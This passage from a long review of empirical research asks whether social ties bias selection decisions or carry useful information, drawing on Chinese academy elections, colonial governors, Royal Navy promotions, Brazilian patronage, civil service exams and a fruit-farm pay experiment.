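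The winners' records are stronger evidence. Connected and unconnected candidates were about equally good when they entered, with median H-indexes of 4 and 4.5. Among winners, the median was 4.5 for the connected and 10 for the unconnected. About 40% of unconnected winners had a paper with at least 100 citations, and connected winners were half as likely to have one. Connected winners had also published fewer papers, so the gap isn't only in citations.

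Average outcomes can mislead when evaluators judge one group more accurately than another, but better information about connected candidates would normally make the winners among them look better, not worse. Potential that isn't yet visible in a candidate's record is also a weaker explanation here than in Spain, where committees were often choosing associate professors with much of their careers ahead of them. The average academy candidate is 58, and the academies are supposed to reward past achievements.

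Among connected candidates, those with weaker records even seem to have done better in the second stage. The connected winners had a lower median H-index than the full group of connected candidates who had passed the first stage. Soft information can weaken the link between a person's record and success, as Bramoullé and Huremović argued about the Spanish exams, but it shouldn't reverse it. Fisman and colleagues speculate that senior scholars may not want more able people from their own city to displace them, in line with theories in which leaders accept less able people in return for loyalty. The reversal could also be partly chance, because there were fewer than 100 connected winners.

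Winners who shared a birthplace with a fellow outside the standing committee had higher H-indexes than other winners. Fisman and colleagues suggest that this is because the academies want geographic balance, and so may set a higher standard for candidates from a city that already has a fellow in the department. If so, a hometown tie to the standing committee was valuable enough to outweigh that disadvantage.

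Citations are a poor measure of quality for engineers, so better information may still help explain the hometown advantage among them. Under its rules, the CAE looks for achievements such as important inventions in practical use or the solution of key technical problems in major projects. Of its candidates, 36% had an H-index of zero, compared with 6% at the CAS. A committee member from the same city might know that a candidate had solved the hardest problems in building a dam, which a citation count wouldn't show. The comparison of winners combines the two academies, so it can't rule out this possibility for engineers.

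But the hometown advantage was about the same at both academies, 5.5 points at the CAS and 5.2 at the CAE. Scientists publish their main achievements, so a committee member from the same city should have little to add. The CAS estimate alone is only marginally significant, but there is no sign that ties helped mainly where the written record was least informative.

### The rule change of 2007

The 5.3 points are an average over two very different periods. A hometown tie added 9.4 points to a candidate's chances in the elections of 2001, 2003 and 2005, but nothing from 2007 onwards. The gap closed because connected candidates' success rate fell, not because other candidates' rose.

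Public criticism had led the academies to raise the share of yes votes a candidate needed from half to two-thirds, so just over a third of the voters could block an election. Two national newspapers also began to print the lists of candidates, which had previously appeared only in the CAS's bulletin and on the CAE's website. Fisman and colleagues speculate that influential fellows could no longer collect enough votes for the people they favored. But the researchers can't separate the effect of the higher threshold from that of the publicity, or of anything else that changed around the same time.

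The disappearance of the advantage fits favoritism well but doesn't prove it, because a fellow with real private knowledge of a candidate would also find it harder to persuade two-thirds of a department than half of it. The winners' records could help settle the question. If the new rules ended favoritism, connected winners from 2007 onwards should have had records as good as those of other winners. Fisman and colleagues' comparison combines all seven elections, so it doesn't show whether they did.

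The academies could also stop fellows from judging candidates from their own city. Fisman and colleagues estimate that this would raise the share of new fellows with a 100-citation paper by only 2.7 percentage points. The gain is small because only 13.7% of winners had a hometown tie, and the tie lowered a winner's chance of having such a paper by 19.8 points (0.137 × 19.8 = 2.7). The estimate is also an average over the whole period, so a ban would probably have done more before 2007 and less afterwards. A ban would still have made the new fellows slightly better by this citation measure. In Li's simulation of American grant committees, by contrast, ignoring reviewers' ties to an applicant's research made the funded projects slightly worse.

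Candidates kept trying to influence elections after 2007, and not only through hometown ties. A court convicted Zhang Shuguang, a senior railway engineer, of taking 47 million RMB in bribes. He had used nearly half of the money to try to buy membership of the CAS, and in 2009 he fell one vote short, although he had never published a peer-reviewed article. In 2011 a provincial transport official failed to get a nomination from a fellow from his home city, then got one from a CAE standing committee member from his home province. He lost in the second stage after it emerged that he had fabricated some of his research contributions or taken them from others.

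### Reforms since 2011

In 2011 both academies published their shortlists and invited public comment at every stage, according to Physics Today's *Chinese academies promise cleaner elections* (2011). Two years later the CAS did not release its shortlist at the usual time. Beijing Review (2014) reported speculation that candidates had been lobbying fellows, against the rules, for a place in the final round.

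The academies made larger changes in 2014. Bai Chunli, the president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told Xinhua in an interview that non-academic factors had interfered with elections (吴, 2014, *排除干扰 回归学术 坚守本质*). The new charter allowed only fellows and scholarly societies to nominate candidates, which removed government departments from the process. After a department of the academy had made its choice, each new fellow also needed the approval of more than half of the voters across the academy. Fisman and colleagues report that people saw this final vote as largely a formality. The Chinese Academy of Sciences (2015) then barred civil servants and Party officials from being candidates.

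These measures limit the influence of officials more than that of friends. The CAE's 2014 rules still required fellows to withdraw only for relatives, such as a brother or son-in-law. A fellow had to leave the room during the discussion but could return to vote.

The CAE has also reduced the number of fellows needed to nominate a candidate aged 65 or younger. In 2014 a candidate nominated by fellows needed three of them, at least two from the relevant department. By 2023 one was enough for candidates in this age group, according to rules reproduced in *Indigenization and inclusion in Chinese academia* (2025). These candidates have fewer fellows to court, but one loyal friend among the fellows can now put them forward.

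Under the same rules, fellows should pay attention to candidates from regions with few academy members, and in 2023 the CAE set aside four places for people who had worked for more than 20 years in remote western areas. A committee that elects someone from an underrepresented region may therefore be following official policy. These preferences mostly concern where candidates work, whereas the hometown study looked at where they came from, so researchers should be able to distinguish the effects of the policy from those of hometown ties.

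Lobbying still worries the organizers. China Daily's *Guide released for selection of academicians* (2023) reported that the national association of scientific societies had issued a notice that year against bribery and vote-buying in the elections. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' rules for the 2025 election included trial measures to prevent people from lobbying for candidates.

That year 639 people were candidates for the CAS and 660 for the CAE, and each academy could elect up to 100, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *China Announces Qualified Candidate List for 2025 Academician Selection* (2025). Together they elected only 144, according to Wang's *Science, engineering academies add members* (2025). Fisman and colleagues' data end in 2013, so they can't show whether any of these reforms changed the role of hometown ties in elections. But the academies publish their candidates'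 names, so researchers could repeat the comparison for later elections.

### Men gain more from ties than women

*Gender-specific favoritism in science* (Bao and Huang, 2024) used more than a decade of data from the same academies and found that sharing a hometown, college or employer with an evaluator can help men more than women. *China must do more to support gender equality in science* (Bao and Huang, 2023), an article for a wider audience, reported success rates of about 11% for men and 6% for women. It also reported that coming from the same city as a committee member, or having attended the same college, significantly improved men's chances but not women's.

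Women consequently needed better publication and citation records to win. Bao and Huang attribute most of the disparity to favoritism that benefits only men, and suggest that Chinese traditions about loyalty between male friends may contribute to it. Some of the disparity could also come from better information, if male fellows spend more time with men from their own city or college and so know more about their work than about the work of women with the same background. But that would not easily explain why men could win with weaker records.

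The finding about colleges complicates the case against the information explanation, which Fisman and colleagues based partly on the lack of a consistent benefit from college ties. That part of the case is weaker if the ties did help men, who make up most of the candidates. The comparison of winners' records does not depend on whether college ties helped.

Bao and Huang recommend making committees more diverse and removing names and other identifying details from applications. More diverse committees could help if fellows mostly favor people like themselves. An academy would find it difficult to keep applications anonymous, because most candidates are well known in their fields and those who reach the second stage at the CAE have to present their work in person.

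### Hometown ties that lower the chance of selection

A hometown tie can also hurt a candidate. Fisman, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Social Ties and the Selection of China's Political Elite*, studied promotion to the Politburo, the group of about 25 people at the top of the Chinese government. Its members come from the Communist Party's Central Committee, which has about 200 members. The Central Committee formally elects the Politburo, but it receives only as many names as there are seats. How those names are chosen is secret, though most experts believe the outgoing Politburo controls the process.

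Central Committee members who shared a hometown with a sitting Politburo member were 5.1 percentage points less likely to join the next Politburo, a reduction of about half from the usual chance. Sharing a college lowered the chance by 9 points. Having worked in the same place made no detectable difference.

Earlier studies found that ties to top leaders help, and they differ from Fisman and colleagues largely because they used a different comparison group. Tsinghua University, China's most prestigious, has produced more Politburo members than any other university. Its graduates often have a tie to the Politburo and often get promoted, so the tie looks useful even if they would have done well without it. Fisman and colleagues therefore compared candidates from the same college or city.

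An invented example shows how much adjusting for college can matter. Suppose graduates of a famous university have a 20% chance of promotion when no other graduate sits on the Politburo and a 12% chance when one does. Graduates of an obscure university never have a tie and have a 5% chance. If nine out of ten unconnected candidates come from the obscure university, unconnected candidates succeed 6.5% of the time. Connected candidates succeed 12% of the time, so the tie seems to help, although it lowers the chances of everyone who has it. When Fisman and colleagues stopped adjusting for cities and colleges and used methods similar to those of the earlier studies, they also found a benefit from ties.

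In the academies, the hometown advantage was almost unchanged after an adjustment for the candidate's city, so the same problem does not explain why the result there was the opposite. The incentives of the people who choose may explain it better. The penalty in the Politburo came mainly from ties to its junior members, which suggests that they were blocking potential rivals from their own hometown or college network. Quotas for particular cities or colleges are a less likely cause, because ties to members who were about to retire, and so would not fill a place in the next Politburo, hurt candidates just as much.

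The penalty was also much larger under Mao Zedong, who campaigned against factions within the Party, than under later leaders. Promoting someone from one's own city may have been risky when others could see it as building a faction. Politburo members probably knew more about candidates from their own circles, and since only about one in ten candidates was promoted, that knowledge should have helped those candidates on average. Rivalry or the fear of seeming partial must have outweighed any such benefit.

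## Patronage appointments in empires, navies and bureaucracies

Under patronage, a tie can affect how the appointee does the job as well as who gets it, because a minister who appoints a cousin to govern a colony may remain the cousin's superior for years. The members of an academy, by contrast, have little control over a new fellow's work after the election. Xu (2017), in *The Costs of Patronage*, notes that even in the United States more than 8,000 senior federal positions are filled at the president's discretion.

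Defenders of patronage argue that patrons have better information about their friends and know which ones are able. They also argue that patrons can hold friends to account, because friends report problems honestly and have a relationship to lose. Loyalty and accountability are a third reason to appoint connected people, separate from favoritism and information, and could justify choosing a friend even if the patron judges friends no more accurately than strangers. Critics reply that patrons give posts to undeserving friends, who then make less effort because they feel safe.

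### Colonial governors who gained and lost a tie

Xu studied the Colonial Office, which administered British colonies other than India from 1854 to 1966. Until 1930, the minister in charge, the Secretary of State for the Colonies, chose governors at his own discretion. A governor usually stayed six years in a colony, controlled its finances and in some colonies could make laws by proclamation. The British government expected each colony to pay its own way, so Xu uses the revenue a governor raised as the main measure of performance. The data cover 456 governors and 70 colonies.

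A governor counts as connected if he and the minister shared ancestors, both had hereditary titles, both went to Eton, or both had degrees from Oxford or Cambridge. Xu counted two men as sharing ancestors if they were no more than 16 steps apart in a family tree. Such relatives are distant, but only 10% of random pairs from the same database of elite families were as close. Two connected men may never have met, but a governor couldn't acquire the tie by doing well in office, because their ancestry and schooling were settled long before.

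Ministers lasted about three years on average and left because of elections and cabinet reshuffles in London. A governor who had been to Eton might therefore serve under another Etonian one year and under a minister he had no tie to the next. About 21% of governors gained or lost a tie during their careers as ministers changed, so Xu could compare the same governor's salary in years with and without a tie.

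Before 1930, a governor earned 12.7% more when he was connected to the minister. Each post had a fixed salary, so the increase came from ministers moving connected governors to larger, better-paid colonies.

To study performance, Xu used governors whose tie changed while they stayed in the same colony, which happened in about 15% of 729 appointments. They did worse in the years when they were connected:

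| Outcome | Difference in connected years |
|---|---|
| Colony's revenue | −4% |
| Spending on revenue collection | −8.9% |
| Spending on public works | −10.7% |
| Chance that British newspapers reported unrest in the colony | +3.8 points |
| Chance that the governor received one of the highest honors | −3.1 points |

Most of the lost revenue came from customs duties. Xu read 405 years' worth of colonial laws and found that governors granted more exemptions from import duties when they were connected. These exemptions mainly benefited the settler elite, according to Microeconomic Insights' *The costs of public sector patronage*.

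A 1930 reform gave the selection of governors to a board that included nominees of the independent civil service commission, although the minister still made the final appointment. After the reform, connected governors no longer earned more or performed worse than unconnected ones. Xu compares the two groups in the same years, so other changes around 1930, such as the onset of the Great Depression, could explain the result only if they affected the groups differently.

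Low revenue isn't necessarily bad for taxpayers. Xu takes no position on whether it harmed the colonies and treats it as a failure to do what London asked. But the cuts to public works and the reports of unrest make it unlikely that connected governors were simply being kinder to the population.

### Weaker incentives as well as poor selection

The 4% fall in revenue probably occurred because governors behaved differently under a minister they were connected to. The choice of weaker governors can't explain it, because Xu compares each governor with himself in the same colony. His ability didn't change when a distant cousin became minister, and the cousin hadn't chosen him for that post. In Spain, by contrast, connected professors may have published less than others after promotion because committees had chosen weaker candidates.

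Xu explains the change with a model in which governors work hard in the hope of a better position later. A governor chooses effort *e* by weighing its cost, *e²/(2θ)*, against its effect on his prospects. The best choice is

*e = θ × β × v*

where *θ* is his ability, *β* is how much he values the future, and *v* is how much an extra unit of revenue improves his prospects. If a governor expects a connected minister to promote him almost regardless of results, *v* is small. If *v* is half as large for him as for an unconnected governor of the same ability, he puts in half the effort.

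A tie can also raise *v*. Ruixue Jia, Masayuki Kudamatsu and David Seim found in 2015 that strong performance, measured by a province's economic growth, improved a Chinese provincial leader's chance of promotion more if the leader had a connection to the top of the Communist Party. They suggest that national leaders can safely promote able people whose loyalty they trust, whereas an able stranger might become a rival. Xu ran a similar analysis on the colonial governors and found the opposite, that connections were a substitute for performance.

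These results come from provincial leaders and don't hold at every level of Chinese politics, since hometown and college ties reduced the chance of joining the Politburo.

The evidence that British ministers also selected worse governors is weaker. After 1930, the governors who were best at raising revenue tended to serve in the colonies with the most revenue to raise. Before 1930 there was no such pattern, which is what we would expect if ministers had given those colonies to people connected to them.

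Xu also used the six-year term to study selection. When a post became vacant, the likely candidates were governors who had completed six years elsewhere, and the share with a tie to the minister varied from year to year. Revenue grew more slowly in colonies that happened to have a vacancy when that share was high. Xu estimates that each year under a connected appointee reduced revenue growth over the whole appointment by 13 percentage points, but this estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. It also includes the effect of weaker effort.

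In the published version of *The Costs of Patronage*, Xu (2018) concludes that patronage distorted who got which post and gave favored officials less reason to perform well.

### Officers with relatives at the Admiralty

Patronage seems to have worked much better in the Royal Navy. Horatio Nelson first went to sea on an uncle's ship, took his lieutenant's exam before a board the uncle chaired, and was a post-captain by 21. Post-captains commanded the larger warships, and were promoted from then on strictly by seniority. The Admiralty in London had to confirm every promotion to post-captain.

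In *Patronage for Productivity*, Voth and Xu (2019) follow 5,848 naval officers between 1690 and 1849. They count an officer as connected if he was within 16 steps in a family tree of the First Lord of the Admiralty or the Admiral of the Fleet, the two most senior naval leaders. They measure an officer's quality by his battle record, which combines the enemy ships he captured or sank and the actions he fought in.

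Connected and unconnected officers had similar records before they became post-captains. In the next five years, those who had a relative at the top when they were promoted gained an advantage of 0.126 captures, sinkings or actions a year, which is large compared with the average of 0.177.

Admirals might have given their relatives better opportunities, and connected post-captains were about 10 percentage points more likely to have a ship to command in a given year. But they also did better than other officers who had ships, even after Voth and Xu adjusted for the number of guns or compared captains of the same ship. The advantage persisted among officers whose relative left office soon after promoting them.

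Duels between two ships are a cleaner test because they usually began with a chance meeting at sea. In a column on an early version of the study, Voth and Xu reported that the British won 67% of the 172 duels in the data, but 87% of those in which the captain was connected. Connected captains lost as often as others, about 9% of the time, but only 3% of their duels ended without a result, compared with 24% for unconnected captains. Voth and Xu think admirals could recognize which of their relatives had the tenacity to fight to the end.

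They interpret the results with a model much like the one in the opening section, in which connected officers perform better than others if the favor is small and worse if it is large.

The promotions show a slope effect. Success in battle raised an officer's chance of promotion more if he had a relative at the top, and losing a ship lowered it more. Connected officers were also more likely to be promoted overall, but this level effect was no longer statistically significant when Voth and Xu compared the same officer's chances with and without a relative in office.

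In their study of promotions in Spain, Bramoullé and Huremović took a weaker link between record and promotion as a sign that committees knew more about a candidate. In the navy, however, the link was stronger for admirals' relatives, perhaps because admirals could tell whether a relative had won by skill or by luck, or because they were more likely to hear about a relative's victories.

The comparison among relatives is better evidence that admirals chose well. Admirals passed over some of their relatives, who became post-captains only later, under leaders with no tie to them. These officers did worse as captains than those promoted by a relative, so admirals seem to have known which of their relatives could fight well.

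This comparison also makes it less likely that connected officers did better only because they came from naval families. Family background did matter. In *Legacy on Deck*, Voth and Xu found that sons of naval officers captured about a third more enemy ships than other officers, even when their patron had died.

Some patrons chose better than others. Voth and Xu estimated how closely promotions followed battle records, and how much relatives were favored, under each of 49 pairs of First Lord and Admiral of the Fleet. Most pairs showed mild favoritism at worst, but a few favored their relatives blatantly. Promoted relatives did better as captains when the pair that chose them followed battle records more closely. Those promoted by the most biased pairs did worse than unconnected officers.

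### Why patronage worked better in the navy

The two studies differ partly because Xu's clearest result is about how a tie changes the behavior of someone already in a post, while the naval study is mainly about who gets promoted. Admirals could have picked the right relatives even if those relatives then worked less hard than they would have without a protector.

There is some evidence that protection weakened effort in the navy too. In 1757 the navy executed Admiral John Byng for failing to recapture Menorca from the French. Voth and Xu found in *Encouraging Others* that Byng's relatives then fought markedly better. They found the same pattern among captains related to other convicted officers, using data on 963 courts-martial, and attribute it mainly to the loss of an influential connection.

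Their promotion study, by contrast, found that the same officer performed better while he had a relative at the top. The results may differ because a relative's conviction both removes a protector and serves as a warning. The effect of ties on effort in the navy therefore remains unclear, but the evidence that admirals selected well is stronger.

Performance was also easier to judge at sea. It was clear whether a captain had taken an enemy ship, and the Admiralty kept records of captures and losses. A colony's revenue was just as easy to count, but it depended on trade and harvests as well as the governor, and ministers relied on the governor's own account of local conditions. An admiral who promoted an incompetent nephew was therefore more likely to be found out than a minister who did the same.

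Failure also did more harm in the navy, and more of that harm fell on the people responsible. A captain who lost his ship automatically faced a court-martial, and one who won received prize money, a form of performance pay. A governor who raised too little revenue could still move to a better colony if he had the right connections. The colony bore the cost because it had to pay for its own public works.

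A comparison of only two organizations can't prove which difference mattered most. But Voth and Xu found that admirals promoted more on merit during major wars, and that connected officers promoted in wartime did especially well afterwards. This fits the idea that patrons choose more carefully when a bad choice could lead to defeat. Better information may also be part of the reason, since wars gave admirals more battles by which to judge officers.

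### Jobs for political supporters in Brazil

Brazilian mayors can fill some municipal jobs without an exam. In *Patronage and Selection in Public Sector Organizations*, Colonnelli, Prem and Teso (2020) studied whether these jobs went to political supporters, defined as council candidates and campaign donors. They linked about 2 million supporters to employment records for 1997 to 2014.

People who support winning parties may differ from those who support losing ones. Colonnelli and colleagues therefore compared supporters of the winner and the runner-up in mayoral elections decided by less than 5 percentage points, where chance largely determined the winner. The two groups had similar careers before the election. In the four years afterwards, 22.5% of the runner-up's supporters had a public job, and the winner's supporters were 10.5 percentage points more likely to have one.

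About two-thirds of the gain was in jobs that don't require an exam. The gain in jobs that do require one may partly reflect fraud in local exams. The gain was larger for candidates who had brought in more votes and for donors who had given more money, as it would be if mayors used jobs to repay support. By a rough estimate, the median donor earned back 1.89 reais for every real donated.

To measure competence, Colonnelli and colleagues used education and earlier pay in the private sector. The least competent supporters benefited most:

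| Supporters | Gain from backing the winner |
|---|---|
| Candidates without the degree normally needed, for jobs that require a university degree | 6.9 points |
| Candidates with the degree, for the same jobs | 5.4 points |
| Candidates in the lowest third by earlier private pay, for any public job | 15.4 points |
| Candidates in the highest third by earlier private pay, for any public job | 9.5 points |

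Better information should have the opposite effect. However, the results by pay could also arise because people who already earn a good salary in a private company have less reason to want a municipal job, so some well-paid supporters may not have applied. This objection applies less to the results by education, but the difference in those results is small.

Colonnelli and colleagues also tested the information explanation by following supporters for longer. If mayors had hired them for hidden talent, that talent should have become obvious after a few years, and the next mayor should have kept them. But many lost their jobs as soon as their party lost power. This is weak evidence against hidden talent, because a new mayor might replace even good employees to reward supporters of their own.

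The same turnover would occur if mayors chose supporters for their loyalty, since loyalty to one mayor is of little use to a rival. The records can't rule out this explanation because they don't show how well supporters did their jobs.

### School directors who answer to the mayor

*How Patronage Delivers* (Toral 2023) measures the performance of Brazilian school directors by how much their students learned. Politically appointed directors became less effective after they lost their tie to the politicians in power. Xu's governors, by contrast, performed worse when they gained a tie.

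Politicians also seem to have held these directors to account. Toral compared appointed directors whose schools just met a student learning target with those whose schools just missed it, and found that those who met it were less likely to be replaced. A politician who wanted only to reward supporters would have had no reason to treat the two groups differently.

In surveys, appointed officials had more frequent contact with politicians than other officials did, trusted them more and shared more of their priorities. Toral argues that these ties help politicians monitor officials and help officials obtain resources. This could explain why the same directors, with the same skills, became less effective without the tie. They may have found it easier to get help from the town hall when they had the tie, so the decline needn't mean that they had been trying harder before.

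Toral's findings are compatible with those of Colonnelli and colleagues. A mayor may appoint a less able supporter to run a school, and that supporter may then work more effectively with the mayor than an equally able stranger would. Whether the school is better off depends on how much ability the mayor gave up, which neither study measures. Colonnelli and colleagues cite evidence that test scores in municipal schools fall when a new party takes power. This could be because less competent people replace the staff, or because the directors who stay lose their political ties.

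Loyalty to a politician benefits the public only if the politician wants good schools. Toral points out that the same closeness also helps corrupt politicians, because loyal officials will help them misuse public money. Outside scrutiny may improve how politicians use their discretion. León and Santos (2024), in *Political Accountability and Bureaucratic Selection*, studied Brazil's randomized audits of local governments and found that they reduced patronage and improved the quality of public employees.

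### Selecting officials by exam

Governments can also select officials by competitive exam instead of letting patrons choose them. The best recent evidence comes from British India, where directors of the East India Company nominated civil service recruits until the 1850s. Robertson (2026), in *Civil Service Exams and Bureaucrat Performance*, cites figures suggesting that about 23% of nominees were relatives of a director and another 55% came from the directors' wider social circles. Some nominations sold for as much as £3,500.

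The last nominees entered the Company's training college in 1856, and after that exams decided who joined. For years afterwards, nominees and exam recruits both ran Indian districts, where a single officer was in charge of the police, tax collection and most other government business. Robertson compared the two groups over the period 1846 to 1885, adjusting for permanent differences between districts and for changes that affected all districts.

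Officers who had entered by exam were about 18 percentage points (roughly 70%) more likely than patronage appointees to be named for good performance in annual evaluations. They collected no more land tax. Famines appeared to be up to a third less likely in their districts, but this result depended on which source of famine data Robertson used.

Nearly all of the advantage came from officers with the highest exam scores. Famines were about half as common under them as under patronage appointees, whichever source Robertson used. Officers who had only just passed were about as good as the average patronage appointee, and no better on any of these measures. So the exam was better than patronage at finding outstanding recruits.

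The East India Company's system was also a poor form of patronage. Its directors nominated young men who had not yet worked in India and would be supervised there by others. The directors had much less evidence of ability than an admiral choosing among officers with years of service, and they couldn't easily hold their nominees to account. An exam might therefore have improved on the directors' choices even if it wouldn't have improved on the navy's.

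Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Diana Moreira and Santiago Pérez (2024) found that after the United States introduced exams for some customs employees in 1883, the new employees had better professional backgrounds, but customs offices did not collect revenue more cost-effectively. Pablo Muñoz and Cristóbal Otero (2025) found that fewer patients died in Chile's public hospitals after the government began to choose hospital directors competitively. The government also raised the directors' pay, so the drop in deaths can't be attributed to the selection method alone.

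Exams can be unfair to outsiders too. In British India, the Indian candidates who passed the entrance exam later scored about 1.5 standard deviations higher than their British colleagues in exams on law, history and Indian languages. Robertson takes this as a sign that the entrance exam discriminated against Indians, since those who got in seem to have been held to a higher standard. But Indian candidates presumably had an advantage in the language exams, so the gap may overstate the discrimination.

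## Managers and loan officers who share ties with those they assess

British admirals promoted more on merit in wartime, but war changes many other things, so it is a weak test of whether evaluators do fewer favors when favors hurt their own interests. In *Social Connections and Incentives in the Workplace*, Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2009) ran a better test on a British fruit farm. They changed how the farm paid its managers and observed how the managers treated workers they had ties to.

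### A fruit farm that changed its managers' pay

The farm hired university students from eight Eastern European countries as both pickers and managers. The students lived in caravans on the site for about 100 days. Pickers earned a piece rate, a set amount per kilogram. Each manager looked after about 20 pickers, assigned them to rows, moved them when they finished a row and replaced their full crates.

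A manager could therefore raise a friend's pay by giving them a row with plenty of fruit or by bringing them empty crates promptly. A picker who waits five minutes of every hour for a crate picks about 8% less.

Bandiera and colleagues counted a manager and a picker as connected if they had the same nationality, lived within five caravan numbers of each other, or had arrived at about the same time. They judged arrival by worker numbers, which the farm gave out in order, since people with nearby numbers went through the same induction. They used these measures rather than asking people to name their friends because a manager might befriend the best pickers. As in the study of Chinese hometowns, two connected people might not have been friends.

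A senior employee decided each day who would work on which field, mainly according to how much fruit was ripe, so the same picker worked under connected managers on some days and unconnected ones on others. Bandiera and colleagues compared each picker across these days to avoid mistaking the talent of well-connected pickers for an effect of their ties. The records list which managers were on a field but not who supervised each picker, so they mainly measured the share of managers on the field who were connected to the picker.

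Managers received a fixed wage until June 27, 2003. After that they kept the same wage and also earned a bonus if the pickers' average output on a field that day exceeded a threshold. They lost the bonus if picking quality fell. The bonus raised managers' hourly earnings by 25% when they won it, and by 7% on average. Pickers stayed on piece rates throughout.

The table shows the average number of kilograms a picker gathered per hour, from Bandiera and colleagues' 2006 presentation of the results:

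| Picker's ties to managers on the field | Managers on a fixed wage | Managers with a bonus |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.95 | 9.11 |
| At least one | 8.27 | 9.23 |

Under the fixed wage, pickers gathered about 1.3 kilograms more per hour on days when they had a tie to a manager. Under the bonus, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. The gap closed because output rose on days without a tie, while output on days with a tie did not fall.

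These averages mix different fields and different parts of the season. Bandiera and colleagues adjusted for such differences in their 2006 draft. They found that, under the fixed wage, a picker gathered 9.5% more when connected to every manager on the field than when connected to none, and earned 9.5% more as well. With the bonus, ties had no detectable effect.

### Why a bonus separates the two explanations

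Managers stopped helping their friends once they were paid for output. If they had been helping friends because they knew them to be better pickers, or because their help was more useful to people they understood well, that help would have raised the farm's output, and the new pay would have given them even more reason to continue.

A model in the draft makes this argument precise. A manager can help either a weak picker, who is a friend, or an able one, who is a stranger. The bonus pays *b* for each kilogram of average output, so with two pickers each extra kilogram earns the manager *b*/2. The manager also values each kilogram the friend picks at *σ*, because it raises the friend's pay. The number *k* measures how much more useful the manager's help is to the friend than to the stranger, and *e* is how hard each picker works. The manager helps the friend if

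*(b/2 + σ) × k × e(friend) > (b/2) × e(stranger)*

With no bonus, the right side is zero, so the manager helps the friend no matter how weak the friend is. Suppose the stranger's effort is 25, the friend's is 10, and *σ* is 0.5. If help is equally useful to both (*k* = 1), the manager switches to the stranger once *b* exceeds about 0.67. If help is three times as useful to the friend (*k* = 3), the manager keeps helping the friend no matter how large the bonus is, which benefits the farm. A large enough bonus therefore ends favors that reduce the farm's output but not those that raise it.

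The published study found that managers on a fixed wage favored connected pickers regardless of ability, but with the bonus they helped able pickers, connected or not. According to Innovation Growth Lab's summary of the study, the bonus lowered the output of weak pickers on days when they had a tie to a manager and raised that of able pickers, especially on days when they had none. More ties between managers and pickers reduced the farm's average output under the fixed wage but not under the bonus.

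Despite these results, managers may have known more about their friends than about strangers. With the bonus, a manager might have used that knowledge to help able friends and pass over weak ones, which would leave friends with no advantage on average. The test shows only that better information was not why managers favored their friends before the bonus. Managers also had little to learn from friendship, because the work was simple and the farm recorded how much everyone picked. Bandiera and colleagues point to steel finishing lines, where the work involves solving problems, and better communication between managers and workers seems to raise output.

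Two patterns suggest that the managers, rather than the pickers, were behaving differently. If pickers had been working harder for their friends, ties should have mattered most under the bonus, when that effort raised the friend's pay, but they did not. The effect of a tie also shrank as more pickers had one. Under the fixed wage, having a tie to at least one manager raised a picker's output by 13% if a quarter of the pickers had such a tie, 8% if half did, 4% if three-quarters did, and not at all if everyone did. A manager with more friends on the field has less time to help each one, but a picker's loyalty to a friend should not depend on how many other friends the manager has.

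The effect of ties was steady within each half of the season and disappeared when the bonus began, whereas it might have faded gradually if managers had lost interest in their friends over the summer. Made-up ties, such as a shared first initial, had no effect under either pay scheme.

The main weakness is that every manager moved to the bonus on the same day, so no group remained on a fixed wage for comparison. In their later review *Field Experiments with Firms*, Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2011) acknowledge that other changes over time are the main threat to their experiments on the farm. They used data from 2004, when they ran no experiment, to help adjust for such changes. The senior employee who assigned people to fields also had new incentives from June 27, but the draft found no sign that he began to treat connected pickers differently.

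Pickers, too, gave friendship less weight when output paid more. From 2005 they worked in teams of five that they formed themselves. When the farm offered prizes to the most productive teams, pickers became more likely to team up with people of similar ability instead of friends, and average output rose by 24%. When the farm only announced how the teams ranked, pickers also moved away from their friends, but output fell by 14%, mainly because of the new teams. One possible reason is that friends are less likely to let each other do all the work. An employer can therefore lose output by separating friends, even if managers' favors to friends are wasteful.

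### Promotions and ratings

On the farm, a manager could help a friend pick more fruit but could not overstate how much the friend had picked. In most offices, supervisors' opinions help decide who gets a raise or a promotion, so a supervisor can favor a friend by rating their work more highly than it deserves.

Zoë Cullen and Ricardo Perez-Truglia studied promotions at a large bank in *The Old Boys' Club* (2023). Managers there moved between teams, so employees got new managers they had not chosen. Cullen and Perez-Truglia used smoking as a source of ties, because smokers tend to take breaks together. Among male employees who smoked, they compared those who got a male manager who smoked with those who got a male manager who didn't. Comparing only smokers removes any general difference between smokers and other employees.

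Men who shared the habit with their new manager spent more of their breaks with him and were promoted faster in the following years, but their effort and performance did not improve to match. Men also advanced faster under male managers than under female ones, while women advanced equally fast under both. Differences in effort or output could not explain this pattern either.

A shared smoking habit isn't evidence of how good an employee is at banking, but it gives the manager time to learn about the employee. If the bank promotes only a small share of its staff, better information alone could raise the promotion rate of employees the manager knows well, as in the example of friends and strangers. The manager might also learn about something the bank doesn't measure, such as whether an employee would be good at leading others. The lack of any gain in performance therefore makes favoritism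 likely but doesn't prove it. The men's performance in their new posts would be better evidence.

Ratings avoid part of this problem because they have no cutoff. Better information should raise some ratings and lower others, leaving the average unchanged, so it can't easily explain why employees close to their supervisor would get higher ratings on average than others with the same performance.

Breuer, Nieken and Sliwka (2010), in *Social Ties and Subjective Performance Evaluations*, compared supervisors' ratings of employees at a company that runs call centers with several more objective measures of the same employees' work. At a given level of measured performance, employees in smaller teams, where supervisors presumably know each person better, got higher ratings. They also found some evidence that supervisors gave better ratings to employees they had rated before.

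These measure closeness only indirectly. Employees in small teams may do useful things that the objective measures miss. A supervisor who works closely with a few people may also simply want to avoid an argument. Employees who stay with one supervisor long enough for a second rating may be those who work well with that supervisor.

A supervisor might also repeat an old rating out of habit. *Can gender and race dynamics in performance appraisals be disrupted?* (Kristal, Bohnet and Hauser, 2025) examined what happened when managers could no longer see how employees had rated themselves. Gender and race differences in ratings remained the same because managers relied on the previous years' ratings. The study did not examine personal ties, but it suggests that a generous first rating could help an employee for years without any further favor.

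A company could apply the farm's test to ratings by rewarding supervisors for accuracy and checking whether employees close to them lose their advantage. Kusterer and Sliwka (2023), in *Social Preferences and the Informativeness of Subjective Performance Evaluations*, ran an online experiment in which they paid only some supervisors for accurate ratings. A company would need an objective measure, like those in the call centers, to tell which ratings were accurate.

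### An Indian bank where shared background improved repayment

Banks have a clearer measure of whether they chose borrowers well. An Ideas for India article on lending and social background explains that a default shows the bank lent to the wrong borrower.

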